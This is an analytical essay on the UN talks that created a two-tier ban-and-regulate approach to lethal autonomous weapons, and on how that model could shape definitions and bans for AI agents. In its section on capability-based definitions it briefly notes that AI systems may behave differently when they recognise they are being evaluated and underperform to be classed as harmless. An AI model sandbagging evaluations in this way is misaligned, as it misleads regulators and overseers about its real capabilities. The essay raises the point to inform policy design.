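# Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest: the UN two-tier approach as a model for limits on AI agents

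## The two-tier approach and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A two-tier approach to regulation bans one class of systems and sets conditions on all the others it covers. Since 2023, most of the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have backed this structure. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Some loitering munitions, for example, circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a tank, and then dive on it. The people who launch such a weapon choose the profile and the area. They will not necessarily know the exact target, time or place of the strike, as Bruun (2024) points out in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute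 (SIPRI).

The case for applying the two-tier structure to AI rests on a resemblance between AI agents and autonomous weapons. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Asked to arrange a holiday, for example, it looks up flights, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays. A general agent does this across many kinds of task. As with autonomous weapons, a person gives a broad instruction and may not foresee the particular steps that follow. Most of those steps are harmless, but some agents might act in ways that nobody could control or undo. A single rule for all agents would either ban harmless ones like the holiday planner or set conditions too mild to stop the most dangerous. With two tiers, a drafter can ban the most dangerous agents and regulate the rest.

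The two-tier approach also has political appeal. Governments that disagree about whether a weapons treaty should exist at all have proposed texts with the same two-part structure. Some of that agreement is superficial, since a government can accept two tiers while wanting to ban almost nothing.

### The convention, the law of war and the expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the specific rules, each banning or restricting one kind of weapon. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth. According to Bruun, three of the existing protocols, on mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, already combine bans with restrictions.

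The protocols rest on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which binds armies whatever weapons they use. Three of its duties recur throughout the talks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and other military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as changing the hour of an attack or giving a warning. All three require someone to judge a situation, and CCW states have agreed that these obligations fall on states and people, not on machines.

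Humanitarian law also forbids any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature or that no one could use lawfully. A weapon with unpredictable effects arguably falls under that ban already, so much of the argument over the banned tier is about whether it would add to the law or only spell out what the law already prohibits.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the expert group) does the drafting. It is closer to a diplomatic conference than to a panel of specialists. Every party to the convention may take part, and states outside it, international organisations and campaign groups also attend. The group works by consensus, so any member state, including each of the big military powers, can veto a proposal. This gives those powers a reason to keep taking part. A review conference, normally held every five years, examines the treaty and sets new mandates.

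Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly includes all UN members and can pass resolutions by majority vote. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but it can request reports, convene consultations and start treaty negotiations outside the CCW.

### Where the two tiers came from

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, had urged states since 2015 to set limits on autonomous weapons. In May 2021 it proposed new, legally binding rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is weapons "designed or used" so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The second is weapons that apply force against persons, however predictable they are, a ban the ICRC based partly on ethics. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target,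 on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (for instance, only where no civilians are present). It also asked for human supervision, with the power to step in and switch the weapon off.

France and Germany proposed a similar two-tier approach with a much smaller ban. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) distinguished "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts without any human supervision by setting its own objectives, or by changing its programme or mission without human approval. A partially autonomous weapon may select and engage targets by itself, but only within a framework that commanders have set. France and Germany then jointly submitted *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies*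 (2021), under which states would commit not to develop, acquire or use weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. Other autonomous weapons would need a legal review, a responsible human being, sufficient human control throughout their life cycle, and safeguards against accidents and diversion.

Unlike the ICRC, France and Germany did not ask for a treaty. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes their intended outcome as measures for states to carry out at national level. Article 36, a British advocacy group, suggested in its *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) that this camp would be pleased with a "rhetorical rejection" of fully autonomous weapons. The criticism is persuasive. No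 army wants a weapon that its commanders cannot control, so states lose little by giving one up. The Franco-German outline would regulate both the tank-hunting munition described earlier and a version that hunts soldiers, while the ICRC would ban the version that hunts soldiers.

In August 2022, France and Germany, together with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, submitted a *Working paper* (2022) asking the expert group to seek consensus on "a two-tier approach". The seven governments reasoned that humanitarian law in effect already prohibits weapons that cannot comply with it, so states should acknowledge this and focus on implementing it nationally. The banned tier remained narrow, covering weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The regulated tier became more specific, requiring commanders to set limits of space and time, humans to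 approve any substantial change to the mission, and operators to have a means of deactivating the weapon unless this was not technically feasible.

States had two rival texts before them in 2023. One came from a mainly Latin American group that wanted a binding sixth protocol. Argentina, Ecuador, Costa Rica and eight other states had circulated a first version, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), the summer before. Its banned tier covers weapons that use autonomous functions to conduct attacks "outside meaningful human control" and whose use breaks humanitarian law or offends the public conscience. A literal reading requires both conditions, so a weapon built to attack outside human control would stay legal as long as its use complied with the law, which can hardly have been the intention. The regulated tier obliges states to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy, review new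 and self-learning weapons, avoid biased data sets, keep a register and report every year on their compliance. When the group submitted a new paper in May 2023, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) listed fourteen sponsors.

The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom proposed the competing text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its banned tier consists of weapons designed to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to conduct attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. For other autonomous weapons, developers must ensure, with rigorous testing and legal review, that people can anticipate and control the weapons' effects as the law requires. Commanders must apply the three duties in each attack, and under one article they may need to consider using an autonomous weapon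 when it would spare civilians better than the alternatives. The draft creates no legal obligation, according to its last article.

The two texts have similar outlines but differ in the duties they would create. A state that joined the protocol would take on new duties and have to report on them, whereas one that endorsed the draft articles would be restating, in more detail, duties it already had. The expert group's May 2023 session did not resolve this difference. The ICRC (2023) described the result as a structure of "non-binding prohibitions and limitations" that could form the basis of new rules, but said more specific and practical rules were needed.

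In January 2024, SIPRI brought government advisers, military lawyers and other experts to Stockholm for a scenario exercise meant to add detail to the two-tier approach. Bruun had noticed that states struggle to name limits in the abstract because so much depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The participants therefore worked through variations on two imaginary loitering munitions, one for use against armoured vehicles and one against people. They seemed to agree that humans should make the decisions about targets, but they disagreed about which targets to allow, which environments to rule out and which methods of processing data to accept. Because they were invited individuals speaking off the record, their disagreements show what the arguments are but not how governments would vote.

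The study also shows that "two-tier" had no fixed meaning. Bruun lists four versions in circulation:

- prohibitions and limits in the first tier, positive duties in the second;
- rules for development in the first, rules for use in the second;
- prohibitions in the first, limits and requirements in the second;
- a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons in the first, rules for "partially" autonomous ones in the second.

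Bruun adopts the third version, in which the first tier bans types and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances and the second governs all other autonomous weapons. The study proposes sorting weapons between the tiers by a test of human agency, which asks whether the people involved can reasonably anticipate and control how the weapon behaves and what it does. This test may be the easiest idea in the weapons debate to apply to AI agents, since it is not defined in terms of targets or war.

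### From 2013 to November 2026

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the early steps, and official papers and press reports cover the rest.

- **2013:** CCW states agree to hold informal expert meetings, which take place in 2014, 2015 and 2016.
- **2016:** The Fifth Review Conference sets up the expert group, which first meets in November 2017.
- **2019:** CCW states endorse eleven guiding principles.
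- **2021:** The ICRC publishes its position, the expert group fails to agree on conclusions, and the Sixth Review Conference extends its work.
- **2022:** Seven European states propose a "two-tier approach", and the first draft of a sixth protocol appears.
- **2023:** The rival texts compete, CCW states instruct the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the General Assembly adopts its first resolution on the subject.
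- **2024:** The expert group begins work on the rolling text under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.
- **November 2025:** In Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), 42 parties call the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations.
- **September 2026:** The expert group agrees a set of elements by consensus, as the chair reported to a United Nations preparatory meeting.
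- **November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference extends the talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The list of 42 includes Pakistan, as well as France and Germany, which four years earlier had proposed measures for each state to take at home. The United States, Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom are not on it. Over those years the two-tier approach gained supporters among middle-ranking military powers and drew some cautious states toward negotiation, but it did not win over the states with the most to give up.

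### Limits on use and limits on capability

The weapons texts set two kinds of limit, sometimes in the same phrase. Use limits restrict what people may do with a system, while capability limits restrict what the system can do, whoever holds it. For a hire scooter, a speed limit in a park is a use limit, and a motor that cannot go faster than that is a capability limit. The speed limit works only if riders obey it or someone catches those who do not. The limited motor works whether or not riders would obey, but it also slows down those with a good reason to hurry.

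Some provisions are easy to classify as limits on use or on capability. The ICRC's proposal to confine weapons to places without civilians is a limit on use. France's proposal to ban weapons that set their own objectives or rewrite their own missions depends largely on what the machine can do, and is the closest to a capability limit among the proposals of those years. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" covers both capability and use.

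Other provisions resemble capability limits but don't limit what a weapon can do. The US-led draft articles prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians. This restricts the designer's purpose but not the weapon's abilities, because a weapon that can find and hit an army lorry can usually hit a civilian one. A requirement to fit an off-switch is also a rule about design, but it adds a feature without removing any ability. The word "design" is therefore too loose for drafters to use to distinguish capability limits from other rules.

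This looseness does limited damage with weapons, because a munition has a narrow purpose and usually belongs to an armed force whose commanders can enforce rules about use through orders and courts martial. General agents have neither advantage. An agent that is good at finding software flaws helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to exploit them. A use limit forbids the theft but leaves the skill available to anyone willing to break the rule, while a capability limit removes the skill for the engineer as well. A use limit also binds mainly the user, whereas a capability limit binds the developer and has to work before release.

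The weapons talks offer less guidance on technical ceilings for AI agents than the two-tier approach might suggest, because negotiators mostly avoided such ceilings. In 2018 the expert group concluded that a general threshold of autonomy based on technical criteria alone could pose difficulty, since autonomy is a spectrum and people's understanding of it changes with technology. Under one of the eleven guiding principles, any measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies, and the draft protocol contains a similar assurance. This made agreement easier, because states could discuss weapons without affecting their civilian industries. An instrument for general agents could not offer that assurance in the same form, because it would regulate civilian technology.

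### The drafting steps

In the weapons talks the forum came first, by inheritance, and its consensus rule has weighed on every line since. A drafter who starts without a forum can take the work in a more natural order:

1. Define which systems the rules cover, so that everyone can tell what lies inside the two tiers and what lies outside both.
2. Draw the ban, and decide whether it turns on a system's capabilities, its intended purpose or its use.
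3. Write the conditions for systems that stay legal, and name who must meet them: the developer, the seller or the user.
4. Choose a forum and a decision rule, which together settle who can block the text and whom it will bind.
5. Decide how to check compliance, including what inspectors may see and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

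## Defining which systems the rules cover

Most weapons treaties begin by defining the weapon. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, has pointed out that this is much harder with autonomous weapons, which the expert group discussed for ten years without agreeing on a definition. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a set of functions that engineers can add to a drone, a gun or a ship. The group finally agreed on the definition in paragraph 25 of its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September 2026, the last day of its final session.

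Delegates call the paragraph a "working characterization", and it neither bans nor permits anything. They argued over almost every word anyway, because a weapon outside the definition falls under neither tier, though humanitarian law still applies to it. The day before adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because it might still change, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

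To fall within paragraph 25, a system must combine one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, and of doing so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), considers the formula a mixed success that leaves key questions open. It differs in several places from the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December:

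| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
| Ability | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Death | Appears only in the name "lethal"; non-lethal uses stay in scope | The system must be able to cause loss of life; non-lethal uses stay in scope |
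| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| People set the target criteria | Still in scope | Still in scope, unless they choose the specific target or group |

### What the system can do

India and Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel's delegate argued that other weapons definitions in the CCW are based on design, because design shows what a weapon is for. China proposed an even narrower test, limited to systems designed primarily to kill people. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August, In den Bosch answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was also very effective against tanks. Norway had objected that morning that design intent is hard to prove, since most weapons are built to produce a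 physical effect that people can use in different ways.

The advocates of a capability test won. Hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record that "capable of" applies to everything that follows it in the definition, and that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant (United Nations). A manufacturer therefore cannot put a weapon out of scope by calling it a surveillance drone. The wording had unusually wide support. When the chair proposed a version without "can" on 31 August, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan all asked the chair to restore it.

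The system must also identify an object (roughly, work out what it is), select it (choose it for attack) and engage it (attack it). ICRC (2026) uses a wider definition that requires only selecting and engaging. States argued for years over whether to add identification, and agreement began to emerge only at the March 2026 session, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies whose researchers attended. Norway called its acceptance of the longer list a big concession. Each added function can exclude more weapons. A simple pressure mine, for instance, arguably selects and engages whoever steps on it but identifies nothing.

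The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* shows why identifying a target is a separate task from deciding what kinds of target are lawful. A commander may rightly decide that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a person or machine still has to establish that the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. South Africa wanted the definition to require that a system can "positively identify" its target. Norway replied that this would exclude weapons that identify targets badly, which most need rules, and the word "positively" was dropped. Reliability should be a condition that covered systems must meet, because including it in the definition would exempt unreliable systems from the rules.

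### Loss of life

The word "lethal" is in the expert group's name, but states have never agreed on what it adds. A September 2025 draft explained it as the capacity to cause death to a person, but that explanation was removed within the week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The December draft still covered a lethal autonomous weapon when someone used it only to injure people or damage objects.

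This did not satisfy Russia, which asked during the last session for the words "causing death to a person". India, Israel, South Korea and the United States preferred "with lethal force". Panama's delegate asked whether the definition would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's arm or leg without killing. Pakistan pointed out that if the definition required an actual death, nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until it had fired. In den Bosch acknowledged that the group needed some phrase of this kind to get consensus.

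In the final text, "capable of" governs "results in loss of life", so the rules can cover a system that hasn't killed anyone, although the second phrase alone sounds like the test Pakistan feared. A drone that could kill a tank crew is still covered when it destroys an unmanned radar. The wording probably excludes little military hardware, because almost anything that explodes can kill, but it would exclude a device that could only jam a radio link.

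### When a person has chosen the target

"Without intervention" is harder to define, because people intervene in every weapon at some stage. Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon stays in scope even if people have programmed it or given it a set of potential targets. It falls outside the scope if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The December draft had no such exemption. Brazil understood the exemption to be for fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after a soldier aims them at one target.

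Switzerland warned that the definition's phrase "specific group" might mean all the tanks in a populated area over a long period, since soldiers often describe groups by their characteristics. Pakistan argued that the second sentence of the definition would then cancel the first. Before adoption, in den Bosch recorded a narrower meaning, under which the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system remains in scope. Paragraph 25 therefore treats a munition released over an area to find anything shaped like a tank as an autonomous weapon, but not a missile fired at one tank.

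Brazil also raised the question of time. A munition directed at a specific target might circle for hours or days while the situation around the target changes. The chair tried to address this concern by requiring personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Singapore answered that nobody can specify the exact moment even for a torpedo, and Turkey said the change would cover existing weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances" instead, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". On the last day, the chair read out understandings that explained groups in detail but did not mention time.

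The exemption also combines a test of what the machine is "capable of" with a test of whether personnel chose a specific target before a particular attack. A munition with both an autonomous and an aimed mode could therefore be covered in one attack and exempt in the next. This works for rules about attacks but causes trouble for rules about design and testing, which must apply before anyone has chosen a target.

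### Networks of sensors and target recommendations

Russia, Brazil and Pakistan wanted the definition to cover weapons whose parts are in different places, such as a sensor on one vehicle and a launcher on another. Earlier drafts did this with the phrase "functionally integrated". The United States and the United Kingdom found the phrase unsatisfactory, and Israel feared it would include outside sources of information that were not really part of the weapon. On 31 August, in den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", saying the simpler words had the same meaning and were less open to different interpretations.

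Sari disputed this in October. The EJIL: Talk! post gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, software elsewhere confirm it and a third unit fire, and these roles may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then list in advance what belongs to the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review new weapons. Under the looser wording, they might have to review a radar or an analysis program merely because it could one day feed data to an autonomous weapon.

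The objection to "operating together" is convincing. Sari also suggests that a single sensor might count because it is capable of contributing to an attack, but this argument is weaker because in paragraph 25 the capability belongs to the whole combination. Australia's delegate also told the group that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that pass information to an autonomous weapon. Such statements show what some negotiators intended, but military lawyers applying the definition will start with its wording.

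Decision-support systems analyse intelligence and recommend targets to a person. If that person chooses the target and a separate weapon carries out the attack, paragraph 25 does not cover the system that recommended it. SIPRI reached the same conclusion about the rolling text and gave the example of AI that Israel has reportedly used to inform its targeting decisions in Gaza. France's delegate said on the morning of 31 August that if a human selects the target, the definition does not cover the system, and existing international law applies (United Nations).

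There is a case for exempting programs that only recommend targets, since they cannot attack anyone by themselves and a definition that included every source of advice might cover maps and databases. But the exemption does not depend on how carefully the person chooses. An officer who approves fifty recommendations in ten minutes has, on the face of it, determined specific targets, just as one who studies a single recommendation for an hour has. In den Bosch told delegates that paragraph 25 was not about human control, which the group would address in later paragraphs. But those paragraphs apply only to weapons within the definition, so their safeguards do not cover the officer who approves fifty recommendations in ten minutes.

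General-purpose AI widens this gap. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can also rank targets if an officer asks it to, although nobody built or sold it as part of a weapon. A definition that covers only systems that carry out attacks excludes such a model, even if an attack depends heavily on its advice.

### Defining AI agents by function

A drafter working on AI agents could borrow the structure of paragraph 25. The definition might cover any AI system that can pursue a goal over many steps, and take actions with outside effects, without a person choosing each step. This defines systems by their function, meaning what they do unaided. The main alternatives are to define them by their scores on capability tests or by the amount of computation used to train them.

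The words "capable of" would matter more for AI agents than they do for weapons. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone connects it to software that lets it use a browser or run code, observe the result and try again. Often one company trains the model, another writes the software and a customer supplies the passwords, so the problem of "operating together" arises in civilian settings too. Rules for the assembled product may not bind the model's developer, but rules for any model that someone could turn into an agent would cover almost every strong model, including those that customers use only as chatbots. Drafters probably have to name both the model and the assembled product, and specify which duties fall on the model's developer and which on whoever assembles the agent.

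Long lists of functions are risky in definitions of agents too. INHR, a non-governmental organisation that spoke at the August session, described agentic AI as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. This is a reasonable description, but a legal test that required all five functions would be easy to evade. A developer could remove the agent's memory between sessions and claim that the rules no longer applied. A shorter test, based on choosing and taking actions, would be harder to evade.

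Human approval is the most difficult part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, sorts agents into five levels according to the role left to the user:

1. an operator, who directs the work;
2. a collaborator, who shares it with the agent;
3. a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences;
4. an approver, who signs off only certain steps;
5. an observer, who watches and can stop the agent.

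Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The same highly capable model can therefore be at the second level in one product and the fifth in another, and a user may be able to move it between levels by changing a setting.

If the law exempted agents whose users approve their actions, developers could add an approval button and users could learn to click it without reading. The chair's distinction between a specific group and a category would partly close this loophole. A user who approves one payment to one hotel has determined that action, but a user who ticks "always allow payments under €500" has only set a category within which the agent chooses, so that agent should stay in scope. A drafter could also apply "capable of" to an agent's settings and classify the agent by the highest level of autonomy at which it can run, so that the duties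 don't vary with the setting a customer chooses. Neither rule would ensure that users think before they approve a single action, so the conditions on use would have to address that.

A definition this broad would also cover the holiday planner. Norway defended broad scope in the weapons talks, arguing that a definition creates no obligations by itself and that states can narrow it later more easily than widen it. The argument is weaker for civilian software, because a student who builds an agent over a weekend cannot employ lawyers to check whether the rules apply, as a few hundred arms manufacturers can.

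The definition of agents therefore needs some counterpart to "loss of life". It might cover only agents that can take actions that are hard to undo or that affect people who never agreed to them, such as moving money, deleting records or running code on other people's computers. The holiday planner would still be covered because it pays for things, but an agent that sorts its owner's photographs into albums would not.

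### Defining them by measured capability

A drafter could instead cover systems that score above a set level on capability tests. Testers might measure how much skilled human work a system can complete without help, or whether it can break into a protected network. Such a score would reflect the danger more closely than a list of functions, since two agents that both act alone may differ enormously in what they can achieve.

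A score depends on the testing as well as the system. A model may fail a task on the first attempt and succeed with better tools, more time or twenty tries. The law would have to specify how hard testers must work to bring out a system's abilities, or a developer could stay below the threshold by putting little effort into testing. INHR also said in its statement on military agents that systems may behave differently when they recognise that someone is evaluating them. A system that underperforms for this reason could be classified as harmless.

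Under a definition based on scores, developers also could not know before training whether the rules would apply, because they can only score a model once it exists. Such a definition would also repeat the mistake that Norway saw in "positively identify". If it covered only highly skilled agents, it would leave out an incompetent agent that has access to a hospital's records and could delete them by accident. Scores are better suited to deciding how strictly the law should treat an agent that is already in scope.

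### Defining them by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Unlike the other approaches, it provides a single number that the developer can estimate before training starts. The EU's AI Act, for instance, already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.

The number is only a stand-in for ability, however, and the relation between the two keeps shifting. Developers find better training methods and better data, so the same ability takes less computation each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a certain level of ability takes C operations today, it will take C/6ᵗ after t years. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the requirement falls as follows:

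- **after one year:** 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵;
- **after two years:** 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴;
- **after three years:** 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³.

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because its drafters are worried about agents above that level. Two years later, a developer could build an equally able agent with less than 3 per cent of that amount, and the law would not cover it. To keep covering the same ability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every fifteen months. That rate is an estimate and may not hold for every skill or size of model. But even if training efficiency only tripled each year, a fixed threshold would be nine times too high after two years.

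Developments in 2026 suggest that this erosion is well under way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. A definition set at 10²⁶ would have missed most of this leading developer's new models, among them some of the most capable. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably work out the figure, and a regulator would need access to the developer's records.

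Lowering the threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations would cover the efficient new agent, but it would also cover older models that used the same amount of computation and can do much less. It might even cover a large weather-prediction model that takes no actions. Training compute also leaves out much of what makes an agent effective, such as the tools it can use, the time it has to work on a problem and the number of copies that run at once.

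Compute is more useful as an early warning than as a definition. A developer planning a very large training run can notify a regulator and prepare tests before the model exists, while the function of the finished system decides whether the rules cover it. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold also have to decide who may change it. Sub-paragraph (c) of the weapons definition allows later changes, but in the CCW any change needs consensus. Norway's delegate warned that a ceiling is hard to move once states have set it. A weapons definition might still be usable after several years of deadlock, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold would be 36 times too high after two years.

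## Deciding what to ban

After defining which weapons the rules cover, drafters have to decide which of them to ban. States and the ICRC have proposed basing the ban on a weapon's effects, its targets or its technical properties. A munition banned under one of these criteria can be legal under the other two.

### Effects, targets and properties

Paragraph 32 of the 2026 elements, as it reached the expert group's last session, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Both conditions must be met, so a weapon fails the test if the commander cannot tell roughly what it will hit, or can foresee a fire spreading through a town but cannot contain it. The December 2025 draft made legality depend on "the circumstances of their use", so the same munition could be legal over open sea but illegal over a port.

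The test resembles one that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) derived from existing law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They concluded that a weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee whether its effects would break the rules, operate it within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to whoever is responsible. Paragraph 32 covers the first two requirements, and the elements deal with responsibility elsewhere.

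The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a second ban, based on the target. It asks states to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. A further clause covers any weapon whose target profile represents people, such as a drone with a camera trained to find human shapes. The ban depends on what sets the weapon off, so a munition that recognises tanks stays legal even though it will probably kill the crew.

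The ICRC gave several reasons for such a ban. It finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which the weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also protected, and a sensor would have to notice that they had stopped fighting. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals could acquire them. The elements do not include the ban. On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the review conference ended, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit it.

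China drew its line by properties. A working paper it submitted in July 2022 separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

1. lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
2. autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole mission;
3. impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
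4. indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions, the setting or the target;
5. evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China classes even a highly autonomous weapon as acceptable as long as it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with humanitarian law.

### The prohibitions on paper

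The negotiators defined the prohibitions mainly by the weapons' effects. The December 2025 rolling text of the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) set out the prohibitions in the first five paragraphs of Box III. Four of them restate existing law, and the chair removed the fifth before adoption.

| Box III | What it forbids | Relation to existing law | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law | Restates it | Paragraph 31; "prohibited" apparently became "must not" |
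| 2 | Using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Restates it in more detail | Paragraph 32; Russia and the United States sought changes |
| 3 | Attacking civilians or civilian objects | Restates it | Paragraph 33 on the day before adoption |
| 4 | Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Goes further | Deleted |
| 5 | Any use that breaks humanitarian law | Restates it | Paragraph 34 on the day before adoption |

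Even the second paragraph, which comes closest to adding something new, outlaws nothing that was legal before. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks by means whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reports that an earlier chair's summary of the talks called the use of such weapons unlawful. The word "anticipated" helps a lawyer advising a commander because it makes explicit what proportionality implies, since commanders cannot weigh civilian harm they have no way of expecting. The ICRC said the paragraph "reflects and operationalizes" the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

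Only the fourth paragraph clearly went beyond humanitarian law. That law mostly governs what armies do in war, so a state can often build and store a weapon that it could never lawfully fire. The paragraph would have told states not to build or store such weapons, except in small quantities for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September 2026, the day before adoption, the chair circulated a draft without it. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the Philippines, New Zealand, Chile, Germany and others expressed regret, and Germany said it still considered the subject integral to any future negotiation. The University of Nottingham's representative asked for at least a sentence telling states not to make or transfer weapons whose use the other paragraphs forbid, since a ban on use alone allows a government to keep a full stockpile and rely on its commanders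 not to use it.

Under the elements, states should still review new autonomous weapons before any war, but the banned tier no longer prohibits building or storing a weapon that fails the review. Dropping the equivalent prohibition from rules on AI agents would be worse, because developers can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

Delegates spent more of that afternoon on the phrase "it is prohibited". Russia wanted to replace it with "must not be used" and called the change a matter of style. Norway's delegate agreed that the two phrases meant more or less the same, but argued that a two-tier approach needs a clear prohibition. Switzerland pointed out that the CCW's preamble refers to prohibiting weapons, and Cuba refused any wording that weakened the ban. After several more similar speeches, the chair stopped the discussion to avoid hearing 41 statements.

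Russia seems to have got its way. On the last day, Turkey's delegate listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those "expressed as must", according to the United Nations transcript. The paragraph on legal reviews had also moved from 38 to 37 overnight, so the negotiators must have cut or merged one more paragraph before it, though the transcript does not show which. Turkey added that it read every "must" as reflecting only a state's existing duties, which for Turkey exclude those in Additional Protocol I. Under that reading, the banned tier would not add any new prohibitions for Turkey.

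An earlier change had already narrowed this tier. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control. By December 2025, human judgement and control had become a requirement that states should meet through a list of measures, so a weapon used without enough control was treated as misused rather than as a prohibited type.

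### Two munitions under three lines

Two loitering munitions could have the same body, engine and warhead. Both search for up to two hours in an area the commander has chosen, obey a radio command to abort, and do not learn in flight. One homes in on the signals of air-defence radars, while the other uses a thermal camera to look for people.

| Line | Radar hunter | People hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Legal where the commander can foresee and limit the harm | Illegal in most places, arguably legal in a few |
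| Target | Legal | Banned everywhere |
| Properties, if a weapon needs all five | Not banned | Not banned |

Under the effects test, the radar hunter is legal over a desert with three enemy radar stations and no towns. It may be illegal near an airport if its sensor cannot tell military radar from air traffic radar, or where the enemy has put its radar beside a hospital. Because the lawyer has to assess each attack, paragraph 32 is closer to a condition on use than to a ban on a type of weapon.

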